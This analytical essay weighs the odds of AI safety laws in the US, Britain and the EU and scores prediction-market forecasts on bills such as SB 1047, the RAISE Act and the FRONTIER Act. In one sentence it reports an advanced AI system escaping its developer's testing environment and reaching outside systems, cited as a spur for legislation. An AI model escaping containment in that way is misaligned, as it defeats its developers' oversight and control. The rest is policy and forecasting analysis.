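A federal AI safety law has to get past the same veto points as a federal preemption law, and by the start of December 2026 Congress had passed neither. Britain's government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but did not introduce a bill. The European Union already has a law that includes rules for such models, but in 2026 it postponed another part of that law. No legislature in any of the three places voted down a safety law.

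### The odds on a federal safety law

A licensing rule would require a company to get the government's permission to train a large model. In March 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) put the chance of such a rule before 2026 at 10%, compared with 21% on Manifold that year. Neither the federal government nor California introduced licences.

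Forecasters thought a much milder federal law was unlikely too. In January 2025, the four people who had answered Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a bill before 2026 a 5% chance. The forecast was still 5% in September, with 126 forecasters. The final crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was 1%. RAND's question counted only laws with binding duties aimed specifically at AI, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, did not qualify.

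The odds were higher on a question that allowed more time and more ways to impose a rule. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. By 3 November the figure was 25%, according to the related questions listed with Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). Having eight fewer weeks to adopt a requirement accounts for only about one point of that fall.

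The question with the most forecasters comes from the annual prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21%, with 820 forecasters. Under the full rules, which appear in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the question resolves "yes" only if a new law or executive order imposes a safety requirement on private AI companies because of how capable their models are in general.

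Polymarket's contract covers only statutes. It resolves to Yes only if the president signs a bill by 31 December 2026 that bans specific AI systems, limits how companies train them or what people use them for, or requires human oversight. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces the rules.

| Question | Platform | Date | Forecast | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
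| Licences to train large models before 2026, in the US or California | Metaculus | 6 March 2025 | 10% | 43 | No |
| A federal AI regulation bill before 2026 | Metaculus | 9 September 2025 | 5% | 126 | No |
| A federal law with binding duties on AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | At closing | 1% | Unknown | No |
| Federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | 9 September 2025 | 35% | 104 | Open |
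| The same | Metaculus | 3 November 2025 | 25% | 108 | Open |
| A federal safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Manifold | 9 May 2026 | 26% | 34 | Open |
| The same | Metaculus | 26 July 2026 | 21% | 820 | Open |
| A federal safety bill signed by 31 December 2026 | Polymarket | 18 May 2026 | 30%, then 23% | Unknown | Open |
| The same | Polymarket | 30 May 2026 | 13% | Unknown | Open |
| The same | Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 9% | Unknown | Open |

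Polymarket's price fell from 30% on 18 May to 9% on 3 June on only about $1,200 of trades. Total trades since the market opened were about $98,200 on the first date, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and about $99,400 on the second, according to ClearMarket. Orrery's *The market moved* records a seven-point fall within a day on about $151 of trades. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) described 13% as the bettors' view, but the price had been 30% twelve days earlier and was 9% four days later.

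Polymarket had offered the same contract for 2025. By Struct's count it drew 499 traders and about $110,000, and it resolved "no".

Some thinly traded prices are logically inconsistent. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* showed a 69% chance of a national safety law before 2029 but only a 66% chance of one before 2030, although any law that meets the first deadline also meets the second.

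### Which laws would count

The forecast is higher on Metaculus (21%) than on Polymarket (9%) partly because executive orders count only on Metaculus. The two questions also differ in which statutes count as safety laws.

If Congress required the largest developers to publish safety plans, hire auditors and report incidents, the ACX question would clearly resolve "yes". The Polymarket question might well resolve "no", since none of these duties bans a system, limits its training or use, or puts a human in charge of it. A law that barred AI companions for children would probably have the opposite result, because restricting a use is enough for Polymarket, but the ACX rules exclude laws that target a particular audience.

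Kalshi had an even broader contract. Under the rules in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law that stopped Americans from using foreign chatbots would count as AI regulation. The price was 32% in March 2026. Some of that may reflect the chance of a trade measure against China, so it can't be compared with the other figures as a forecast of safety law.

### Voluntary measures in place of binding ones

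An executive order was the fastest way for the ACX question to resolve "yes" because it needs no vote in Congress. In early May 2026 the White House announced that it was studying an order to vet new AI models before release. One trader on Manifold, who had put the chance of a federal requirement at 12% seven weeks earlier, switched sides and bought "yes" at about 31%. He had asked an AI system with web access for a new estimate and got 45%.

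Another market moved the other way in the same week. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* reports that the chance of Trump ordering mandatory reviews before release fell by 18 points on 6 May. It attributes the fall to agreements signed the day before, which let a Commerce Department centre test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. This explanation is plausible, because the president has less reason to force testing on companies that already submit to it, but a price move on one day can have many causes.

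Trump signed an order at the start of June, but the reviews it set up were voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The trader who bought at 31% correctly predicted an order but wrongly expected it to be binding.

In July, while members of Congress were preparing a new safety bill, an advanced AI system escaped its developer's testing environment and reached outside systems. Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cited the incident as a reason for the bill. A forecaster should have checked whether the odds jumped afterwards.

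There is little sign of one by 26 July. Manifold's 26% on 9 May should have fallen to about 18% by then if a "yes" was equally likely on any remaining day of the year. Metaculus stood at 21%. The three extra points could reflect the incident, the new bill or a difference between the two sites' users. The contest's design also made the Metaculus figure slow to change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, only forecasts standing on 17 January counted for the $10,000 prize pool, so many of the 820 people had little reason to update theirs.

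The July figure also predates the rest of the summer's incidents and the safety accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September. The accord is voluntary, so it can't resolve any of these questions as "yes". It could raise or lower the odds of a binding rule. Companies that have publicly accepted a set of controls will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring those controls is unworkable. In the short run, though, an administration that has just reached an agreement is less likely to impose requirements, and the price moves in May suggest that traders thought so too. Without other news, the late-July figure of 21% should have fallen to about 4% by the start of December.

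### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill Houchin was promoting came out of an attempt to trade safety duties for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them.

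The preemption clause drew most of the opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling. His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also objected to preemption. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two technology trade groups supported the draft.

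Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising the safety part, and on 23 July they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The duties in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) grow with a company's size:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
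| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, with a compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

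The FRONTIER Act is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would replace. Its main duties would apply to a company with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion developing AI, whereas those in California and New York start at $500 million in revenue. Developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights, a duty both states dropped unless someone dies or is injured. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million, compared with a total limit of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

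The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. California and New York dropped their proposed bans on unsafe releases, and this power would give supporters of those bans something close to what they wanted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to Capitol Releases, though he wanted some flaws fixed.

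The July version narrowed the preemption clause. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which are already law, although the word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive. The summary mentions no expiry date. The June draft covered more state laws but only for three years, so a state that cared mainly about audits could have been worse off under the July version.

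On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would let those stricter state laws stand. She also wanted wider incident reporting and new audits for companies that use AI systems to help build the next models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

Trahan's change makes the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to enact. Republicans and the industry stood to get preemption in exchange for accepting audits and federal oversight. Without it, Republican senators have less reason to vote for the bill, and Trump has less reason to sign it. Democrats who rejected the June draft have much more reason to support the new version. The change may be sensible for a party about to take over the House, but growing Democratic enthusiasm isn't a sign that the bill is closer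 to becoming law.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats are planning many AI bills for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

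The FRONTIER Act will almost certainly expire without passing when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. As of September, it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

In the new House, the first obstacle is a dispute among Democrats about who will write the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from their own committees. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not taken a position. His rival for the post, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee of both chambers.

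Democrats also disagree about which AI rules they want. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies modelled on bank charters. Trahan's separate draft would make developers liable for harm their systems cause. Even if Democrats agree that AI needs rules, they could spend two years choosing between these proposals.

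In the Senate, 56 Democrats need four Republicans to end debate. That is easier than finding the seven Democrats that Republicans would have needed for a deal on preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI's count before the elections. The Institute thought in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that no deal was the most likely result. Some House Republicans are interested, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas helps lead a new cross-party AI safety caucus, but only a few dozen of the 435 House members belong to it.

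Getting Trump's signature is probably the hardest step. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 members of the House and 67 senators, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the Metaculus question on safety checks.

The elections should raise that forecast less than a supporter might hope, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose they doubled the chance that Congress passes mandatory safety checks by the deadline, from 20% to 40%. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance Trump would sign such a bill, and a separate 10% chance of a binding regulation or executive order. The overall chance then rises from about 17% to 24%. But a Democratic Congress will tend to pass stricter bills than a divided one, and Trump is less likely to sign those. If his chance of signing falls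 to 25%, the overall chance rises only from about 17% to 19%.

Supporters can improve these odds by attaching a safety provision to a bill that Trump needs, such as a government department's budget or the annual defence act. National Law Review gives children's online safety and chip export controls the best chances, since both have support in each party, but says many other proposals may make no progress before the 2028 elections.

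### Stopping a bill without a vote

A committee chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the schedule, even if most members would vote for it. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for this power to decide which proposals a legislature considers.

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven of those bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" but still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

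Splitting the package sent the safety rules to a separate committee in their own bill, without the popular provisions that might have helped them pass. Each committee can now approve the part it likes, and the grants for research and teacher training are much easier to support than audits of AI companies.

House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but members of the majority party rarely defy their leaders by signing one. Public support for regulation doesn't guarantee a vote. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, the California Democrat Sam Liccardo said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

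A letter from the White House can be enough to stop a state bill. Doug Fiefia's 2026 AI safety bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Given the letter, Fiefia most likely withdrew it because of pressure from Washington, although other problems may have contributed. The episode apparently didn't hurt him with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%.

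Agenda control is hard to forecast because it produces little news. When a chair keeps a bill off the schedule, traders have no event to react to, and in a small market nobody may bother to lower the price as the deadline approaches. A forecaster should therefore usually assume that a stalled bill is less likely to pass than an old price suggests.

### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, almost all the uncertainty is about whether the government will introduce a bill. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons that July. The government controls most of the Commons' timetable. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it doesn't block bills that the winning party promised in its manifesto.

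A forecaster using the American method would list the votes that a bill must survive, find that a Labour government should win nearly all of them, and so give a high estimate for a promise that the government has not kept. If there is a 15% chance that ministers introduce a bill in a given year, and a 90% chance that it passes once introduced, the chance that it is introduced that year and passes is 0.15 × 0.9, or about 14%.

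In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its plans for the session, the British government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The accompanying list of around 40 bills did not include one on AI, an early warning that legislation might not follow. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, nevertheless promised legislation within the next year. His promise amounted to a confident forecast, and it was wrong. The government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill by the autumn of 2026.

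Ministers had reason to wait because they were courting investment from American AI companies and, from January 2025, faced a Trump administration hostile to foreign regulation of those companies. They could delay without abandoning the promise or asking Parliament to reject it. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes has twice introduced a general AI bill in the Lords, but bills from members outside the government seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

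The most useful evidence for forecasting a British bill is whether ministers have published a draft, opened a formal consultation or named the bill in a King's Speech. Another statement that they intend to legislate should change the forecast very little.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with different starting dates for different duties. The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and border control.

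The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the European counterpart of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Providers must document all such models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025 and remain in force.

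The high-risk duties, like Colorado's 2024 act, were postponed. Most were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, in August 2027. But the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would move the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The EU adopted the package in 2026.

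Whether "the AI Act" would take effect on time therefore depends on which of its rules is meant. A forecaster in 2024 would have been right to expect that frontier developers would face binding European duties by the end of 2025, but wrong to expect that hiring software would have to meet the high-risk rules by the end of 2026.

The Omnibus needed votes in the European Parliament and among the member states, but the standards could be delayed without a vote. That delay made it harder for supporters of the high-risk duties to defend the original date, because companies would have had to comply before the standards explaining the rules were finished. A legislator could vote for more time without voting against the duties.

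Inaction usually favours opponents of new rules, as in Britain, where companies face no new law unless the government acts. But it favours supporters once a law has a fixed starting date. The EU's high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 if its institutions had done nothing, so opponents had to get a change through before then. Before estimating the chance of a postponement, a forecaster should check what happens if nobody acts, and whether the people who must agree on a delay have enough time to do so.

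## How accurate the forecasts were

Scoring a forecast requires a resolved question and a probability given before the outcome was known. Few forecasts about AI safety laws meet both conditions. Most of the federal questions are still open, and the only known market prices on the 2025 moratorium almost certainly date from after the Senate vote. That leaves about five separate events, of which SB 1047 is the best documented.

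### Scoring SB 1047

Newsom vetoed the bill, so the outcome counts as 0 and each forecaster's Brier score is the square of the chance they gave the bill of becoming law. Someone who relied on Newsom's ordinary veto rate of 15% would have given it an 85% chance and scored 0.85² = 0.72. Manifold's price of about 50% soon after the Assembly vote scored 0.25, and its later price of 23% scored 0.053. Neel Nanda's estimate of an 80% chance of a veto scored slightly better, at 0.04.

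The 23% figure is undated, but it comes from a copy of Manifold's page made on 20 September 2024. That was three days after Newsom's speech warning of a chilling effect and nine days before the veto, so traders had probably taken the speech into account.

These scores rank forecasts of a single event, and chance can easily decide such a ranking. A likelihood ratio better shows how much the veto revealed. A veto was about 5 times as likely under Manifold's late forecast as under the ordinary veto rate (0.77 / 0.15), which is decent evidence against treating SB 1047 as an ordinary bill. It was only about 1.5 times as likely under the late forecast as under the 50% forecast from the start of the month (0.77 / 0.5), so the veto is weak evidence that traders knew more by late September. Over many bills, a forecast of 23% beats one of 50% only if the true chance of enactment is below 36.5%, the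 midpoint between them, and nobody can observe the true chance for one bill.

### Why a final price earns no credit

According to Struct's list of trades, one trader bought 500 "no" shares at 99.9 cents each near the end of Polymarket's contract on SB 1047, for a maximum gain of 50 cents. That price implies a 0.1% chance of "yes", a forecast that scores a nearly perfect 0.000001, but the trader was almost certainly acting on news of the veto. Comments on Manifold also show people buying "no" while discussing the governor's press release.

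One remedy is to average the score over the whole time a question is open. If the Metaculus crowd had forecast its final 1% throughout, its baseline score would have been 98.6 out of 100 instead of 19.9. Metaculus also gives a peer score, which compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability for the right answer with the average for the other participants. The crowd's peer score was 7.3, which roughly means it gave the right answer a 57% chance when a typical participant gave it 53%. Pooling the forecasts therefore helped a little.

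Another remedy is to fix the scoring date in advance. Metaculus chose 9 August 2024 for SB 1047, when the bill was still in the appropriations committee's suspense file. Nobody could have learned the outcome from the news by then, but a score from that date is weak evidence of how well people judged what the governor would do.

Averaging daily scores can overstate accuracy when a question stays open long after the outcome is practically settled. Good Judgment Open's question on the moratorium ran for 209 days, but the Senate voted on day 25. A forecaster who gave the moratorium a 40% chance until the vote and 3% afterwards would average about 0.02. That looks excellent, but she would have scored 0.16 on each day before the vote.

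### The resolved questions

The table below leaves out closing prices and the 3% forecast for Texas's HB 1709, which dates from after the legislative session ended. Three rows are specifically about the RAISE Act: Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law* and Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025).

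Good Judgment Open's last crowd forecast on the act was 58.8%, but the figure had jumped by almost 28 points in a day. The question was due to close as soon as Governor Hochul signed or vetoed the bill, so the jump probably reflects news of a deal or of the signature. The table therefore uses the previous day's forecast of 31%. It also uses the single Brier score, which is half what Good Judgment Open would report.

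| Question and platform | Earlier forecast | Brier score | Later forecast | Brier score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law, Manifold | About 50%, soon after 28 August 2024 | 0.250 | 23%, 20 September 2024, 35 traders | 0.053 | No |
| California AI safety law in 2025, Manifold | 51%, 31 January 2025, 10 traders | 0.240 | 52%, 13 September 2025, 13 traders | 0.230 | Yes |
| New York AI safety bill in 2025, Manifold | 24%, 8 June 2025 | 0.578 | 63%, 13 September 2025 | 0.137 | Yes |
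| RAISE Act is law by 1 January 2026, Manifold | 63%, 2 August 2025, 19 traders | 0.137 | 43%, 16 December 2025, 32 traders | 0.325 | Yes |
| RAISE Act signed by 31 December 2025, Manifold | 59%, 16 August 2025, 6 traders | 0.168 | 49%, 15 December 2025, 19 traders | 0.260 | Yes |
| RAISE Act is law before 7 February 2026, Good Judgment Open | – | – | About 31%, a day before the last update | 0.476 | Yes |
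| Licences to train large models before 2026, Metaculus | 10%, 6 March 2025, 43 forecasters | 0.010 | – | – | No |
| The same, Manifold | 21%, January 2025 | 0.044 | 21%, September 2025 | 0.044 | No |
| Federal AI regulation bill before 2026, Metaculus | 5%, January 2025, 4 forecasters | 0.003 | 5%, 9 September 2025, 126 forecasters | 0.003 | No |

The nine rows are much less evidence than they look, because they cover only five separate events: SB 1047, California in 2025, New York in 2025, licences and the federal bill. Four of the rows depended on whether Hochul signed one bill, and two are the same question about licences. Even the five events aren't fully independent, because the same companies lobbied against several of the measures.

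The low scores at the bottom of the table reflect easy questions more than skill. Hardly anyone expected Congress to regulate AI in 2025, and a forecaster who answered 5% without doing any research would have scored as well as the crowd. The earlier forecasts on the three state laws have an average score of 0.26, counting the New York rows as one event, which is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

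The questions also over-represent famous bills. People write forecasting questions about bills that are already in the news, usually because those bills have powerful supporters or opponents. A bill that dies in committee with little attention seldom gets a market. The table can therefore suggest how well forecasters predict the fate of famous bills at a late stage, but not how accurate they are on ordinary ones.

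### Three tests of bias

Counting each event once, the earlier forecasts average 34%, which implies that 1.7 of the five events would end in "yes", and two did. If anything, forecasters were slightly too pessimistic about safety bills passing, but the difference is far too small to mean much. Detecting a ten-point bias with reasonable confidence would take about 70 independent questions of this kind.

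How accurate the forecasts look also depends on what counts as success. If the RAISE Act counts as a failure because the deal with Hochul weakened it, only one of the five events was a success, and the average forecast of 34% looks too high. But most of these traders were forecasting whether a bill would be signed, not how strong the law would be.

The claim that forecasters overrate preemption is even harder to test without earlier prices on the 2025 moratorium. If anything, the written forecasts suggest that forecasters underrate it. Several specialists thought the Byrd rule would block the moratorium, but it did not. LawAI correctly judged that an attempt to add a moratorium to the 2025 defence bill was unlikely to succeed. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America* looks back at a prediction that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would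 find it unconstitutional. Trump issued the order within two months, but the court has not ruled on it.

Eric Neyman's Manifold market will soon add one more case, though one result would not establish a bias. If Congress passes no preemption law by 3 January 2027, the market's 38% price from November 2025 will have a Brier score of 0.144, and its 24% price from March 2026 will have a score of 0.058.

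The third claim is that forecasters do better once a bill reaches its last veto point, usually the governor. But having fewer obstacles left need not make a bill's outcome easier to forecast. Suppose a bill has an 85% chance of passing the legislature and then a 50% chance of being signed. A calibrated forecaster starts at 42.5% and should expect a score of 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.244. If the bill dies in the legislature, she can drop to 0% and score 0. If it passes, she moves to 50% and should expect 0.25. Among bills that reach a governor, then, scores will not improve at that moment, however good the forecasters are. Any improvement has to come later, from news about what the governor intends.

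Newsom's speech helped forecasters on SB 1047. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.053 at the 23% price recorded after it. In New York, forecasts became much more accurate when the legislature passed the RAISE Act, then less accurate as the governor's decision approached.

### How the RAISE Act markets went wrong

Manifold's main market on the act rose from 63% in August 2025 to 70% on 6 December and 80% on 8 December. The 80% forecast would have scored 0.04.

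On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul wanted to rewrite the bill. She had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on amendments with its sponsors. By 16 December the price was 43%. Hochul signed the bill three days later.

Part of the fall could have come from a rule change. The creator said on 6 December that a substantially weakened act would still count, but added on the 11th that a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53 would not. Hochul had proposed almost exactly that. But the smaller Manifold market required only a signature by the end of the year, and it fell too, from 60% at the end of October to 49% on 15 December. In the main market, nearly all the probability that "has become law" lost went to the answer for an act that had passed the legislature but not become law. Most traders seem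 to have feared a veto or a missed deadline.

Forecasters probably misread the news. Hochul's rewrite made the June text much less likely to survive, but a governor who sends back her own draft is usually looking for something she can sign. A trader who separated the two questions might have expected a much weaker law and still put the chance of a signature near 80%. Because MultiState had reported a veto threat, a fall to 70% would have been reasonable, but the 31% on Good Judgment Open is much harder to defend.

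The main market did not resolve until 9 January 2026 because the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted. The market's creator thought the signed deal might overlap too little with the original to count, so they gave both texts and the rules to Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and planned to poll colleagues on Slack if the models disagreed. Both models answered "has become law", according to Manifold.

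The question's creator had also been trading, and sold about 18,000 units of "no" before resolving it, explaining that this removed any incentive to decide either way. That was a decent way to handle the conflict, and nothing suggests bad faith. Still, for several weeks traders were partly betting on how one person with a position in the market would interpret an unpublished text. A price of 43% reflects both that risk and the chance of a veto, and an outside reader can't separate the two.

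### What research has found about markets and crowds

Most studies of political forecasting concern elections. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied in the same year that the comparison was unfair because polls measure opinion on the day and aren't forecasts. Once they adjusted the polls for the tendency of early leads to shrink, the polls were more accurate than the market.

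Prediction markets with more money aren't always more accurate. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. By their measure, 93% of PredictIt's markets were accurate, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Yet PredictIt capped how much each person could stake, and Polymarket had by far the most money. The exchanges listed different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

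Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a fairer comparison by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to enter probabilities on 261 geopolitical questions. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the entered probabilities. But the probabilities entered by teams were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the result away from 50%. The way a site combines forecasts can therefore matter more than whether it is a market.

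Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) found that market prices were fairly well calibrated close to the deadline but too close to 50% when it was far off, so unlikely events were priced too high and likely ones too low. There is a hint of this in the table. The long shots, such as licences at 21%, ended in "no", while the two state laws that passed in 2025 seldom traded above 65%. Five events can't confirm the pattern, but it is a reason to lower a 20% forecast somewhat when the deadline is far off.

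Findings about election forecasts may not carry over well to bills, because pollsters can sample the millions of people who decide an election, whereas a bill may depend on one governor or one committee chair. Markets with enough traders can at least respond to changes in the legislative calendar. When the Senate majority leader, John Thune, declined to schedule a vote on a cryptocurrency bill in 2026, the bill's price on Polymarket fell by 8.5 cents in a day to 15.5 cents, according to The Defiant's *Traders Push CLARITY Act Odds Into 2027 After Thune Skips Cloture Filing*. Kalshi's price for any law of that kind fell from 30 to 22 cents, but Kalshi's price for enactment before 2028 rose slightly, so traders were treating the decision as a delay.

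### Thin trading, hedges, insiders and play money

AI bills seldom attract that much attention. On Manifold, total trading on whether California would pass an AI safety law in 2025 grew by 210 units of play money, from 1,097 to 1,307, between 31 January and 13 September. Each new user receives 1,000 units for free. SB 53 went through most of the legislature in that time, and the price moved by one point. The market closed on 4 October, after Newsom had signed the bill, and about three-quarters of all the trading came in its last three weeks.

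A thinly traded market can still have a price close to that of a larger one. In August, Manifold's smaller RAISE Act market had six traders and 199 units of trades, and its price was four points below the larger market's. Traders most likely copied the larger market, in which case the smaller market's price added no information, even if it was reasonable.

Another source of error is emotional hedging, or betting against the outcome you want, which one SB 1047 trader described in *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. When most traders support safety bills, hedging should lower the price of passage, while wishful thinking should raise it. The slight pessimism in the table fits hedging, but one trader's account is weak evidence of a general bias.

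Inside information has a more mixed effect. A governor's aide who trades on knowledge of the decision makes the price more accurate but takes money from other traders. If honest traders expect this often, they may leave, making the market thinner. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the SB 1047 veto, and one commenter on Manifold assumed that Newsom had authorised the leak. In New York, Assembly member Bores said that the final talks took place in the week of the signing. The price was 43% that week, so anyone who knew the talks were going well could have bought cheaply. Either few such people were trading or they staked too little to move the price.

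Exchanges and legislators have begun to take the problem seriously. In March 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket announced new safeguards and surveillance tools after two senators proposed a bill that threatened their business (Sweet, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies*). At the end of April the Senate barred senators and their staff from betting on prediction markets (Fortune, 2026). Senators Todd Young and Elissa Slotkin want to stop all federally elected officials and government employees from using inside information to bet. The Senate's rule doesn't cover a state governor's aides, who know most about bills like SB 1047.

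The evidence on play money is mixed. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004) compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on 208 American football games and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. But football fans have plenty of public statistics and see results every week, so they can easily learn from mistakes. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported that Brier.fyi, a site that compares platforms, had found Manifold less accurate than the others. Manifold also hosts far more obscure questions, which may explain part of the gap. Most known prices on state AI bills come from Manifold, and they probably deserve a wider margin of error than a Metaculus forecast with a hundred participants.

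### Tests of AI forecasters

AI systems could in principle forecast the hundreds of state bills that no one trades on. Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news, asked language models for several forecasts and combined them. On 914 questions from five platforms, including Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold, it scored 0.179, worse than the human crowds' 0.149. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model on ForecastBench, its continuing test, scored 0.101, while its panel of top human forecasters scored 0.081. On a straight-line projection, the models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028. The best model in that comparison, GPT-4.5, is now long out of date.

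These scores cover many subjects, and a system that forecasts share prices or weather well may still be poor at predicting what a governor will do. A Manifold trader used an AI system that put the chance of a binding federal safety rule in 2026 at 45%, which looks too high so far.

Tests on past questions can also overstate how accurate the models are. The *Forecasting newsletter* describes a paper on two ways this happens. One is temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. For example, the training data of a model trained in 2025 may include Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Limiting searches to old pages doesn't fully prevent leakage, because websites update them. Manifold's page on the RAISE Act has been online since at least August 2025, but it now shows the final answer and the argument over how to resolve it. The other problem is that a high score may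 come from features of the test and not carry over to real forecasting. The cleanest check is to record forecasts on open bills and wait for the outcomes, which can take up to two years in Congress.

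## Using failure probabilities to decide what to support

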